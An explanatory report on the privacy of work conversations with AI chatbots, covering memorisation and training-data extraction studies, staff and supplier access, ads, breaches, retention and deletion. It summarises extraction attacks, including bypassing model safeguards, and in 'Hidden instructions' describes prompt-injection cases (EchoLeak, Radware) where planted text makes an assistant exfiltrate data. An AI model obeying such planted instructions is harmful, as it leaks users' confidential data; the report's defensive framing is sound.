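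Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, gave models the beginnings of passages from their training data and checked whether the models continued the passages word for word. Larger models did so more often, and longer beginnings also made it more likely. The type of text may also matter. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, in *Hoovered up as a data point*, cite research that found a higher risk of leaks for text with special characters, such as the @ in email addresses.

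Even a memorised passage stays hidden until somebody extracts it. Chatbots can give a different reply each time they receive the same prompt, so extraction is partly a matter of chance. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Memorization in Language Models via Probabilistic Extraction*, express this with a simple formula. If the model reproduces the passage with probability *p* on each attempt, the probability of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is

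1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is one in 1,000, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is about 63%. Someone is therefore much less likely to find the memo by accident than by looking for it. Having the memo's opening lines would also help, and a former colleague is more likely to have them than a stranger. But a chatbot can also invent a convincing memo about a factory closure, so a competitor who received the real one would have no easy way of knowing it was real.

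### What researchers have extracted

In the earliest major study of this problem, *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a small language model on emails between employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. They recovered three credit card or social security numbers from the model.

They also tested Smart Compose, the Gmail feature that suggests how to finish a sentence, which Google trained on users' emails. They planted made-up phrases in the training data and measured how much more likely the model became to produce them. Even a phrase planted 10,000 times was only about 1,000 times more likely than a random alternative, which was still far too unlikely for anyone to extract. This is evidence that a provider can train on private messages without making them easy to recover, although Smart Compose used a far smaller model than today's chatbots.

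In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained on web pages. They generated 600,000 pieces of text with it, used statistical signs of memorisation to choose 1,800, and checked those against the training data with OpenAI's help. They found memorised text in 604 of them, of which 46 named individuals outside news stories and 32 included contact details. Some memorised strings came from only one document, but in the examples the researchers list, that document repeated the string at least ten times. If an employee pasted in a long error log that repeated the same password many times, the conversation would be a similar document.

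*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that chatbots trained to behave as helpful assistants can be more prone to repeating their training data than they seem. The researchers found an instruction that made ChatGPT stop behaving like an assistant and produce long runs of other text, which they compared with about nine terabytes of public web text. For $200, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages that matched word for word. About 17% of the outputs they tested for personal information contained some that the model had memorised. They told OpenAI about the weakness 90 days before publishing.

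More recent work has focused on books, because authors and publishers are suing AI companies over copyright. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel. For most of the books tested, however, even the largest models had not memorised most of the text. This difference helps in judging the risk to a memo. The web is full of copies of Harry Potter and quotations from it, whereas a memo that one person pastes once is much more like an obscure book, and far shorter.

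Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried the same with four commercial models. They recovered about 77% of the first Harry Potter novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3 without needing to bypass the models' safeguards. They recovered about 96% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue, after they had recovered 4%. Newer models have since replaced all four, but the experiment shows that safeguards that make a model refuse to repeat a text do not remove the text from its weights.

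Conversations with users may enter training at a later stage than books and web pages, when the provider teaches the model how to respond to requests. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, found that models repeat material from this stage too. Much of the output closely paraphrased the training examples, and they estimated that a search for near-identical wording would miss at least nine tenths of the repeated material. A paraphrase may be just as damaging to a business, since a competitor who learns that a factory is closing doesn't need the exact wording.

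None of these experiments recovered other customers' conversations from a commercial chatbot, but most could not have detected one. Nasr and colleagues counted a passage as memorised only if it matched text on the public web, so they would have missed a private memo that ChatGPT repeated. The experiments show that models can repeat their training data, but not how often that data includes work conversations.

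### Has it happened to a company?

No published case confirms that text from one company's chatbot conversations reached another user because a model had trained on it.

Amazon is the most cited example. In January 2023, Business Insider reported on internal messages in which an Amazon lawyer told staff not to give ChatGPT confidential information, warning that OpenAI might train on what they typed. She added that she had already seen "instances where its output closely matches existing material". Many later accounts treat this as proof that ChatGPT had leaked Amazon's secrets.

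The timing makes it unlikely that ChatGPT had learned from Amazon employees' prompts. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than two months earlier, and says the underlying model finished training in early 2022. OpenAI did update ChatGPT in those weeks, so outsiders can't completely rule out that employees' prompts had already affected it, but there are simpler explanations for the similarity. Amazon publishes a lot of technical documentation, and former candidates post its interview questions online. Two competent answers to the same programming problem can also look very similar. In the reported messages, the lawyer did not identify the matching material or say how it could have reached OpenAI.

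The Samsung disclosures are not a confirmed case either. To confirm one, a company would need to find something distinctive, such as an invented, unpublished project name, in a chatbot's answer to an outsider, and rule out a leak by some other route.

The closest confirmed case involved private messages, not work data. In January 2021, users of Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot, noticed real people's names and addresses in its replies. Its maker, Scatter Lab, had built it from messages that people had submitted to another of its apps for relationship advice. The chatbot picked its replies from a database of about 100 million real sentences, so it could repeat messages without having memorised them. Filters had failed to remove the personal details, so anyone chatting with it could see them. The country's privacy regulator fined the company that April.

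### What users know about training

In Grosse and Ebert's 2024 survey of regular chatbot users in the UK, 53.8% did not know that providers could use their data to improve a model, and 76.5% were unsure whether they could opt out. Most people in the interviews in Germany a year earlier had also never heard of ChatGPT's training setting. Awareness may have improved since then, especially among Claude users, who had to respond to a pop-up about training in 2025.

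In a 2025 paper, Malki and colleagues reported a survey of 211 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a month. They did not mention privacy in the survey's title or description, to avoid attracting people who already worried about it. Only 7% of participants said they had opted out of training. Participants found the risks of training and memorisation plausible when they read about them, but many had previously known little about them. In their written answers, some were cynical about privacy or overwhelmed by how complicated AI is.

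The 7% figure suggests that most people stay with whatever the provider has chosen. Anthropic's decision to turn training on by default and Microsoft's decision to drop it from its new app therefore probably affected more conversations than the choices of all the users who went looking for a setting. The other 93% were not necessarily content, since some may not have known about the training and others may have used services that did not train on their chats.

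Many participants also believed that opting out or deleting data would make a model forget what it had already learned, which is generally wrong. For example, an employee who uploads a client's contract on Monday and opts out of training on Friday may think the contract is safe, but the opt-out covers only later conversations.

### Can anyone check that an opt-out works?

Some users, including one of the German interviewees, think the setting does nothing. Nobody has published evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Microsoft trained on conversations after promising not to, but ordinary users cannot check.

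A business contract protects an employer better than a setting protects an individual, because it makes the provider's promise a legal duty. A provider that broke it would risk lawsuits and the loss of its most valuable customers. How much the contract protects depends on its exact wording. The ban in OpenAI's agreement covers any use of customer data to develop or improve its services. Google promises not to "train or fine-tune" its generative models on Workspace customers' data without permission. Microsoft promises not to train foundation models on what people enter into Microsoft 365 Copilot, but that wording does not appear to cover smaller models, such as one that ranks search results. The employer also has to discover a breach of the contract before it can act.

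Audits can partly verify what AI companies say about how they handle data. OpenAI says it has completed a SOC 2 audit, in which an independent accountant examines a company's controls, in this case for security and confidentiality. Google lists SOC reports and certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. An auditor can look at internal records that customers can't see and test whether the company follows its stated procedures. If these include keeping business conversations out of training data, the auditor may test that step on a sample. A certificate alone does not show whether the step was tested, so an employer with very sensitive data should ask for the full report and check.

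Individuals with personal accounts can't demand such a report, and technical tests are not much help to them either. Researchers have developed tests that estimate whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, found that even powerful versions worked poorly under realistic conditions. Given one text from the training data and one from outside it, they would pick the right one less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers also had to train many comparison models to run these tests, which is far beyond what an employee could do.

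Proof that a provider had broken its promise would more likely come from a whistleblower, a regulator or a lawsuit that forced the provider to open its records. Employees have better reason to worry about the exceptions that providers disclose. For example, someone who distrusts OpenAI's switch but clicks thumbs down on a conversation about a client has still allowed OpenAI to train on that conversation.

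## Who else can come to see work data?

Other people can see a work conversation even if no model is trained on it. Besides the employer's administrators, some of the provider's staff, suppliers and partners are allowed to handle it under current terms. Bugs, stolen passwords and incorrect file permissions can also expose it to people who were not meant to see it.

### Staff and contractors who read chats

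| Product and date of information | Who may read conversations | Permitted reasons |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal accounts (undated) | Authorised OpenAI staff and service providers | Abuse or security incidents, support and troubleshooting, legal matters, improving models unless the user has opted out |
| ChatGPT Enterprise (undated) | Authorised OpenAI staff | Resolving incidents, recovering conversations with the user's permission, legal requirements |
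| OpenAI's service for developers (July 2026) | Authorised OpenAI staff, plus specialist contractors | Engineering support, suspected abuse, legal compliance |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max (June 2026) | Anthropic staff, and only designated safety staff for policy enforcement | Feedback that the user agreed to share, enforcing the usage policy |

OpenAI lets people read chats from personal ChatGPT accounts for four reasons, and opting out of training removes only one of them. OpenAI says it logs every access and limits access to people who need it, but it also asks users not to enter sensitive information they would not want reviewed. It may send selected portions of content to outside companies for people or software to label.

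By default, Anthropic's employees cannot open conversations from personal Claude accounts unless one of the two exceptions applies. Google warned in its 2025 notice for personal Gemini accounts that human reviewers, some of them working for other companies, read some chats.

The terms for managed accounts allow narrower access, but they vary by plan. An undated guide from Usercentrics, which sells privacy software, describes the Enterprise rules and groups ChatGPT Team, now called Business, with the service for developers. OpenAI's terms for that service, which ConductAtlas archived in July 2026, allow both employees and contractors to see stored data. The Reddit user who objected that OpenAI's staff and others could still view chats in ChatGPT Team seems to have read the policy correctly. According to Microsoft's documentation in 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot had opted out of human review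 in abuse monitoring on Microsoft's cloud service.

None of these companies publishes how many conversations its staff read. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so people could read only a tiny fraction of the conversations, and the German interviewee who pictured somebody reading every one was mistaken. Software can examine far more, and the archived terms allow OpenAI to run any business data through automated classifiers, partly to learn how customers use its services. According to Usercentrics, the classifiers produce metadata about the content but do not keep the content itself.

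Some jobs probably attract more review than others. A lawyer summarising evidence in an abuse case, or a security engineer asking how a piece of malware works, might trigger a safety filter with legitimate work, while the support worker's complaint about a phone bill is unlikely to.

### Suppliers, affiliates and connected apps

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated on 24 August, covers personal accounts. It allows the company to disclose data to suppliers of services such as hosting, customer service, web analytics, payments and search, which may handle the data only on OpenAI's instructions. Affiliates, companies under the same control as OpenAI, may use the data themselves in any way consistent with the policy. If OpenAI merged or went bankrupt, it could disclose personal data to the other parties in the deal and transfer it to a successor.

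Anthropic's consumer policy of 8 July 2026, in the copy archived by ConductAtlas, also allows the company to share data with affiliates, service providers and business partners for purposes that include research, auditing and safety investigations. Neither policy covers content the companies process for business customers. For managed accounts, the employer's contract governs that content. These contracts usually require the provider to tell the employer who its subcontractors are, but few employees will see the list.

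Connected apps are a bigger gap, because the provider's terms no longer cover the data once it reaches them. Under the July policy, Claude may send a user's prompts, along with its own replies and instructions, to a connected service, whose privacy policy then applies. Some connections stay open until the user switches them off. Anthropic says that before connecting a service, users should make sure they have the authority to grant access and are not breaching a duty of confidentiality. An employee who connects the company's project software to a personal Claude account takes on that responsibility, probably without realizing it.

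OpenAI says that for managed accounts, the organisation controls which internal sources its staff can connect. But a connection can involve colleagues who never chose to use the chatbot. Members of ChatGPT Business can set up tasks that start automatically when something happens in Gmail, the messaging service Slack or the code-hosting site GitHub. For Slack, the member adds ChatGPT to each channel the task will monitor, so other people's messages there can trigger it.

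A fault at the project-management company Asana in 2025 shows how connecting a chatbot to other software can put work data at risk even when the chatbot's provider does nothing wrong. On 1 May, Asana launched a server that let its customers' chatbots read and update their projects. On 4 June it discovered a bug that could have shown one organisation's information to users of the server in other organisations. The bug affected about 1,000 business customers. Asana took the server offline, fixed the bug and restored the service on 17 June. It said that the bug could have exposed only what each connected user was able to see, and that it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

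### Advertisers

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 and has since extended them to other countries. According to the October 2026 version of OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the ads may appear on the Free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription, but not on Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise or Edu. An employee who uses a free account for office work may therefore see ads based partly on the topic of that work.

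OpenAI's systems choose ads using the current conversation, the user's general location and information from the advertiser. If personalisation is on, they can also use past chats, saved memories and the user's reactions to earlier ads. If it is off, users still see ads based on the current chat. OpenAI does not show ads in temporary chats or near conversations about health or politics.

OpenAI gives advertisers totals, such as the number of views and clicks, but not chats, names or network addresses. An advertiser can still learn more when somebody clicks on its ad. Suppose a finance manager uses a free account to ask how a company can delay paying its suppliers, then clicks on an ad for an insolvency adviser below the answer. The adviser's website receives the visitor's network address, which may belong to the manager's company. Because the adviser knows what the ad was for, it could make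 a good guess at the subject of the chat.

OpenAI's European policy says that it may also receive information from advertisers about users' purchases, for example to show more relevant ads to people on the Free and Go plans.

Separately, OpenAI shares some user data with social networks and advertising platforms to advertise its own products on other companies' sites. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI changed its US privacy policy on 1 May 2026 to explicitly allow this sharing. On a help page from August, OpenAI says it shares a browser or device identifier, the user's network address, or a "hashed" email address or phone number (one converted into a fixed string of characters). It says it may add details such as whether the user has signed up for the free plan, but does not share conversations or uploaded files. Users can opt out under "Marketing Privacy" in the data controls.

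Anyone who can match these identifiers to a person can tell whose they are, although OpenAI describes them as not showing a person's real-life identity. The same email address always produces the same string, so a social network that already has the address can hash it and find the person's account. The network then learns that this person uses ChatGPT, but not what they use it for.

### Do providers sell conversations to data brokers?

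Some of the Reddit users in Ali and colleagues' study feared that their data would end up with data brokers, companies that collect and sell information about people. The terms of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two providers that many of them discuss, do not support this fear. OpenAI says that it does not sell users' data or share their ChatGPT conversations with advertisers. Anthropic's July policy says that it does not "sell" personal data as the applicable laws define the word. California's definition is broader than the everyday one because it includes exchanging data for something valuable other than money.

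The trade publication PPC Land saw some tension between OpenAI's new data practices and the promises the company made when it announced advertising, but concluded that those promises remained intact "in letter". Nobody has published evidence that either company sold conversations to a broker.

Browser extensions have also passed chatbot conversations to a data broker. In December 2025, the security company Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free browser extension with more than six million users on Chrome, had been copying people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and other chatbots since July. Related extensions brought the total to about eight million users. Koi traced the data to BiScience, a broker affiliated with the extension's publisher. The publisher disclosed in its privacy policy that it collected prompts and replies and passed them on for marketing analysis,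 but people had installed the extension to protect their privacy.

An extension like this reads the page inside the browser, where the text is no longer encrypted, so it can copy chats from a managed account as easily as from a personal one. The provider's contract with the employer doesn't prevent this. An employer can prevent it by controlling which extensions staff install on work computers.

### The chat-title bug of March 2023

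On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI took the service offline that day and published an explanation on 24 March. ChatGPT's servers shared a pool of connections to a fast temporary store that held some user information. If a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the answer could stay on the connection and be sent to the next user whose request used it. A change OpenAI made on the morning of 20 March caused many more cancellations than usual.

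In some cases, a stranger could also have seen the first message of a new conversation, as well as the titles. OpenAI did not say how many people this affected. The bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period, including names, email addresses, billing addresses and the last four digits of their cards. OpenAI fixed the bug and added a check that returned data belongs to the user who requested it.

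These were all personal accounts, because OpenAI did not yet sell managed ones. A managed account might not have helped, since a contract cannot prevent a programming error.

### Shared chats in search results

ChatGPT users can create a link to a conversation and send it to someone. In the summer of 2025, users sharing from a personal account could also tick a box to make the chat "discoverable", and smaller text explained that it could then appear in web searches. At the end of July, Fast Company reported that Google listed nearly 4,500 shared conversations. The news site 404 Media later reported that a researcher had collected almost 100,000.

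OpenAI removed the option within a day or so of the first report and worked with search engines to take down the results. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, called the feature a short-lived experiment that gave people too many chances to share things by accident. The chats did not carry their owners' names, but the contents could identify them. In one, somebody had asked for help rewriting a CV for a particular job, and TechCrunch easily found the person's LinkedIn profile from the details.

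In August, Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Without warning users, Grok's share button published each shared chat on a page that search engines could find. xAI did not respond to Forbes's request for comment. The Help Net Security article *AI chatbots are sliding toward a privacy crisis* mentions both cases and notes that private sharing remained available in ChatGPT.

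Who can open a link to a shared chat depends on the type of account. Only members of the same workspace can open a link from ChatGPT Business, and OpenAI sends anyone else to the home page with a message that they have no access. Owners of Enterprise workspaces can turn off shared links, which Business does not allow. An employee who uses a personal account to send a colleague a link to a chat about a client should assume that anyone who has the link can open it.

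### Stolen accounts

A thief who gets into an employee's account can read the whole chat history. In June 2023, the security company Group-IB reported that data traded by criminals over the previous year included ChatGPT login details from 101,134 infected devices. Malware had copied the passwords saved in browsers. OpenAI said that the cause was this malware and not a breach of its own systems. The figure doesn't show how many conversations anyone read, and Group-IB did not separate work accounts from private ones.

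Kaspersky's *ChatGPT at work*, published later that year, describes an advertisement offering a company's paid ChatGPT account for $40. Sellers advised buyers to leave the owner's chats alone and delete any messages they sent after each session. Most buyers presumably wanted a cheap subscription, but the advice would also help a spy go unnoticed by the owner.

Employers can reduce this risk in managed accounts through single sign-on, which makes staff log in through the company's own system. The company can then require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, and cut off access when someone leaves. A personal account has only the protection the employee has chosen, and employees who leave keep every work chat in it.

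### Breaches at providers and suppliers

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese chatbot provider DeepSeek that anyone could open online without a password. It held more than a million log entries, some containing users' chats. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz got in touch. Neither company has said how many people's chats were in it or whether anyone else had copied them. Because the chats came from the provider's logs, users who had deleted chats from their visible history might still have been exposed.

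A larger leak came to light in October 2026 at 302.ai, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that the research site Cybernews found 17.6 million exposed files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information. Cybernews did not confirm any malicious access. The files also included business documents, according to *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026). Some of the logs were customer-support conversations about sex dolls. These customers presumably thought they were talking to a shop and may never have heard of 302.ai. The number of people affected is unknown.

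OpenAI's best-documented supplier breach exposed much less. In November 2025, an attacker stole data from Mixpanel, a company that OpenAI used to analyse traffic on its website for developers. The data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and account numbers, mainly of people with developer accounts. OpenAI did not say how many people were affected. It said that no chats, passwords or payment details were involved, but a list of people who build software with OpenAI's models at named companies is still useful to a fraudster. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and warned those affected to expect fraudulent emails.

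### What a workplace assistant finds in company files

Colleagues can also see things they should not when an employer connects a chatbot to its files. Suppose a personnel officer has a spreadsheet that lists 12 of a warehouse's 40 jobs as due to be cut next year, and saves it in a folder on SharePoint, Microsoft's file-storage service. When a colleague cannot open it, the officer shares the folder with the whole company and forgets about it. For months nobody else opens the spreadsheet, because nobody knows it is there.

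A shift planner then asks Microsoft 365 Copilot what the company has planned for the warehouse next year. Copilot searches the files the planner has permission to open, finds the spreadsheet and gives the relevant rows to the model. The planner reads in the answer that twelve colleagues will lose their jobs.

Copilot followed its rules, since Microsoft says it never returns stored company data to users who lack access to it, and the planner had access. An ordinary search might have found the same file, but the planner would have needed a reason to look for it. The planner may now have a problem too, because the audit log can record that Copilot opened the spreadsheet on the planner's behalf.

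The same thing can happen to an employee's own documents. If the support worker saves a draft complaint about her manager in a folder that her whole team can open, a colleague who asks Copilot about problems in the team could get a summary of the complaint.

The main remedy is to correct the permissions. Microsoft's Purview tools check weekly for overshared data. An employer can also give a file a sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", that encrypts it. Copilot can then use the file's content only if the user has the right to extract it as well as view it, so an employee might be able to open a file that Copilot will not summarise for them.

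Nobody has a reliable figure for how often this happens. According to the security company Concentric AI, quoted by Help Net Security, tools such as Copilot exposed about three million sensitive records per organisation in the first half of 2025. Concentric AI sells products that address the problem, and the fact that an assistant could reach a record doesn't necessarily mean the wrong person read it.

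Confidentiality labels can also fail to keep emails away from an AI tool. From January 2026, a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat caused it to summarise emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders even when the emails were labelled confidential and the employer had set a policy to keep Copilot away from them. Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February, and BleepingComputer reported the fault later that month. Microsoft did not say how many business customers were affected. It said the fault gave nobody access to information they were not already authorised to see, which is consistent with Copilot summarising users' own emails for them. The fault still matters to employers that had decided to keep certain messages out of AI processing entirely.

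### Hidden instructions

A chatbot receives the user's request and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and cannot always distinguish instructions from other content. An outsider can exploit this by placing instructions in an email or document that the chatbot will later read. If the chatbot follows them, it may look up confidential material and send it outside the company without the employee noticing.

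In June 2025, the security company Aim Security described EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email from a stranger could have made Copilot send out information from the recipient's emails and files without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft had already fixed it on its own servers and said that no customers were affected. That September, another security company, Radware, described a similar weakness in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when it was connected to Gmail. OpenAI had fixed it in early August, and Radware knew of no real attacks that had used it.

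Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, pointed out in 2025 that such a theft needs a chatbot that can access private data, read text from outsiders and send information out. Removing any one of these three conditions prevents it. An employer could let an assistant read customers' emails but not the personnel files, or let it search both but block it from sending messages or opening web addresses. Either choice makes the assistant less useful, so employers will be tempted to leave everything connected.

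## How long are work conversations kept, and does deleting them work?

Some of the Reddit users in Ali and colleagues' study doubted that deleting a chat erases it. Under the providers' terms, deletion erases most chats from their servers, but it can take a month. In a managed account, the employer may also hold a copy that the employee cannot delete.

A conversation can exist in up to four places. The chat history and the provider's servers each hold a copy. The employer may keep a compliance copy for lawsuits, investigations or regulators, and a model that the provider trained on the conversation may contain a trace of it. Pressing "delete" clears the conversation from the chat history at once and usually schedules the provider's copy for deletion. It may not affect the employer's copy, and it cannot change a model that has already finished training.

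### How long providers keep chats

According to the November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the user's account immediately and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. Neither the user nor OpenAI's support staff can restore it. The suspicion that deleted chats are only hidden is therefore correct for up to a month. Anthropic sets the same 30-day limit for personal accounts in *How long do you store my data?* and for business customers in *How long do you store my organization's data?*

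The providers differ more in what they do with chats that nobody deletes.

| Product and date of information | If nobody deletes the chat | If the user deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal accounts (November 2026) | No time limit | Erased within 30 days |
| ChatGPT Business (May and November 2026) | No time limit by default | Erased within 30 days |
| ChatGPT Enterprise (May and November 2026) | No time limit, unless an owner sets one of at least 90 days | Erased within 30 days |
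| Claude Free, Pro and Max (undated) | No fixed limit | Erased within 30 days |
| Claude Team (undated) | No fixed limit | Erased within 30 days |
| Claude Enterprise (November 2026) | No time limit, unless an owner sets one of at least 30 days | Erased within 30 days |
| Gemini app, personal accounts (May 2026) | 18 months; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | No fixed period in the Gemini notice |
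| Gemini app, managed accounts (May and June 2026) | 18 months; the administrator can choose 3 or 36 | Hidden from the user; the employer's rules may preserve it |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (undated) | Depends on the employer's retention policy | A hidden copy can stay until the policy's period ends |

These defaults probably matter more than the 30-day countdown, because few people go back and delete old chats. A ChatGPT user who pasted in a customer list three years ago and forgot about it probably still has it in their account.

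OpenAI's *Data governance and compliance* (2025), last updated in May 2026, gives 90 days as the minimum retention period for ChatGPT Enterprise. An employer therefore cannot set it to delete every chat after a month, although employees can delete their own chats sooner. OpenAI also warns that a shorter period leaves ChatGPT with fewer past chats to draw on.

In Claude Enterprise, the retention period runs from the last activity in a chat, and opening the chat counts as activity. Anthropic's *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans* gives the example of a chat whose last message is on 1 March. With a 30-day period, Anthropic deletes it after 31 March if nobody opens it. If the employee opens it on 20 March, the 30 days start again. Chats inside a project follow the project's retention period instead, which is unlimited unless an owner sets one. An employer could therefore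 set a 30-day limit for chats and still have project chats from years ago.

Chats that stay out of the history are kept for less time. In personal Gemini accounts, Google keeps temporary chats and new chats started with "Keep activity" off for 72 hours. OpenAI may keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

### What can outlast deletion

OpenAI makes exceptions to the 30-day limit for security and legal obligations, and for chats it has already de-identified and separated from the user's account. If human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity, because the chat is no longer connected to the account.

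Disconnecting the support worker's chat from her account would not remove the customer's name from the text.

Anthropic has several longer periods, which apply to both personal and business accounts unless stated otherwise:

- If its safety systems flag a chat as breaking the usage policy, it keeps the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven.
- If a user rates a reply, it keeps the data associated with that feedback for five years.
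- If the user of a personal account allows training, it may keep a de-identified copy in its training systems for up to five years.

Anthropic promises not to train future models on chats users have deleted, but does not say whether deleting a chat removes a de-identified copy made earlier.

In ChatGPT, deleting a chat does not delete files the user saved to the Library or Space, which store files separately from chats. A customer spreadsheet may therefore remain in the user's account after they delete the conversation they uploaded it to. Archiving a chat doesn't reduce how long it is kept either. According to OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT*, disconnecting an app such as a mailbox stops future access but leaves the data in conversations that already used it.

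Saved memories can also remain after a user deletes the chat they came from, as OpenAI told users when it introduced the feature in February 2024. Temporary chats do not create or update memories, according to OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*.

Microsoft 365 Copilot also stores memories separately from conversations, as entries among the contacts in the user's mailbox. *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, explains that when a conversation is deleted, any memory drawn from it stays until the user or an administrator removes it. Retention policies and legal holds did not cover these memories in May 2026. An employee who deletes a chat about a grievance may therefore leave a memory of it behind. An employer that has to preserve evidence could also lose a memory if the employee deletes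 it.

### Microsoft's hidden copy, step by step

Microsoft documents the employer's copy in the most detail. Copilot saves prompts and responses in a hidden mailbox folder that neither the employee nor an administrator is meant to open directly. The employer can create a retention policy that keeps messages for a set period, deletes them after a set period, or does both.

Microsoft describes what happens next on an undated page about retention:

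1. A program called a timer job, which typically takes one to seven days to run, looks for messages whose retention period has ended.
2. It puts them in a second hidden folder, called SubstrateHolds, where they stay for at least a day.
3. The next time the job runs, it permanently deletes them, unless a legal hold or another retention policy requires the employer to keep them.

Deletion can take much longer than the policy suggests. If an employer tells Microsoft to delete messages after one day, the first run may take another seven days, each message then spends at least a day in SubstrateHolds, and the second run may take seven more, for a total of 16 days.

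When an employee deletes a chat before the retention period ends, the messages move to SubstrateHolds and stay there. Under a 30-day policy, a prompt deleted on day 10 is hidden from the employee but remains searchable until shortly after day 30. Microsoft warns that the messages visible in an app are "not an accurate reflection" of what the employer retains.

If an employer deletes a former employee's account, messages subject to retention move to an inactive mailbox, where the same rules apply and authorised staff can still search them.

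Employers' existing policies can start to cover more conversations without anyone editing them. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) extended policies for "Microsoft Copilot experiences" to all supported Copilot apps, because the policies had not covered conversations in some of them.

These policies can also cover personal accounts. Microsoft says an employer can retain prompts and responses from apps such as ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and the consumer version of Copilot if it has set up Purview to capture their content. If Purview has captured a prompt that an employee typed into a personal ChatGPT account, deleting the chat in ChatGPT removes OpenAI's copy but not the employer's.

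### The employer's copy in other products

Since June 2026, Google has let employers use Vault to set retention rules for the Gemini app, either for a fixed period or indefinitely. These rules override the employee's deletions and activity settings, as a legal hold does. In *Temporary chats and conversation deletion control for Gemini* (2026), Google says it always honours Vault rules that an employer has set. A temporary chat in a work account may therefore be kept for longer than 72 hours.

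An employer that downloads ChatGPT Enterprise's compliance logs decides how long to keep its copy. OpenAI can delete an item from its own systems within 30 days of a request, but it has no control over the employer's copy. Employees who want to know how long that copy will be kept have to ask their employer.

Anthropic's Compliance API keeps its activity feed for six years, according to the December 2026 version of Anthropic's *API and data retention*. A record that an employee used Claude on a certain day could therefore outlast the chat by years. Anthropic also stores transcripts of sessions run on employees' own computers in Claude Code or Cowork, its tool for office tasks, for six years by default. If an employer sets a shorter retention period for conversations, it applies to these transcripts too, but an employer that has never looked at the setting may be keeping far more than it realises.

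### The support worker's message over six months

Suppose the support worker regrets her remark about her manager and deletes the conversation the same day. What remains depends on the account and its settings.

In the first case, she used a free ChatGPT account on her own phone. She had turned training off, did not rate the reply, and saved no file or memory. OpenAI's safety systems did not flag the chat. In the second case, she used Microsoft 365 Copilot, and her employer's only policy keeps messages for 90 days and then deletes them. The third case is the same as the second, except that the employer's lawyers had already placed her mailbox under a legal hold because of a dispute with the customer.

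| Time since she deleted it | Personal ChatGPT account | Managed Copilot account | Managed Copilot account under legal hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Gone from her history, but probably still on OpenAI's servers | Gone from her chats, but searchable by authorised staff | Gone from her chats, but searchable by authorised staff |
| 30 days | Erased | Still searchable | Still searchable |
| 90 days | Erased | Still searchable, usually for about another week | Still searchable |
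| 180 days | Erased | Erased | Still searchable until the hold ends and the timer job runs |

If the customer first threatens to sue two months after the complaint, a hold placed then would still save the message, but one placed after four months would be too late.

None of this affects the reply she pasted into the customer system, or any copy that a traffic inspection system made on a work laptop. In a managed ChatGPT Enterprise account, what remained after 180 days would depend on whether her employer had downloaded the compliance logs before the message was removed from them.

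### Zero data retention

Some business customers can arrange for the provider not to store their prompts. This arrangement, called zero data retention, mostly applies to the API, which companies use to build a provider's models into their own software. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to detect abuse. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it keeps neither their prompts nor the model's responses after processing a request.

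This arrangement has exceptions too. In the November 2026 version of its developer documentation, OpenAI says that customers need its approval and that some features store conversations or files until the customer deletes them. If a scan finds that an uploaded image may show child sexual abuse, OpenAI keeps the image for human review. It can also withdraw the arrangement for particular models with written notice to the customer. Any outside service connected to the model follows its own retention rules.

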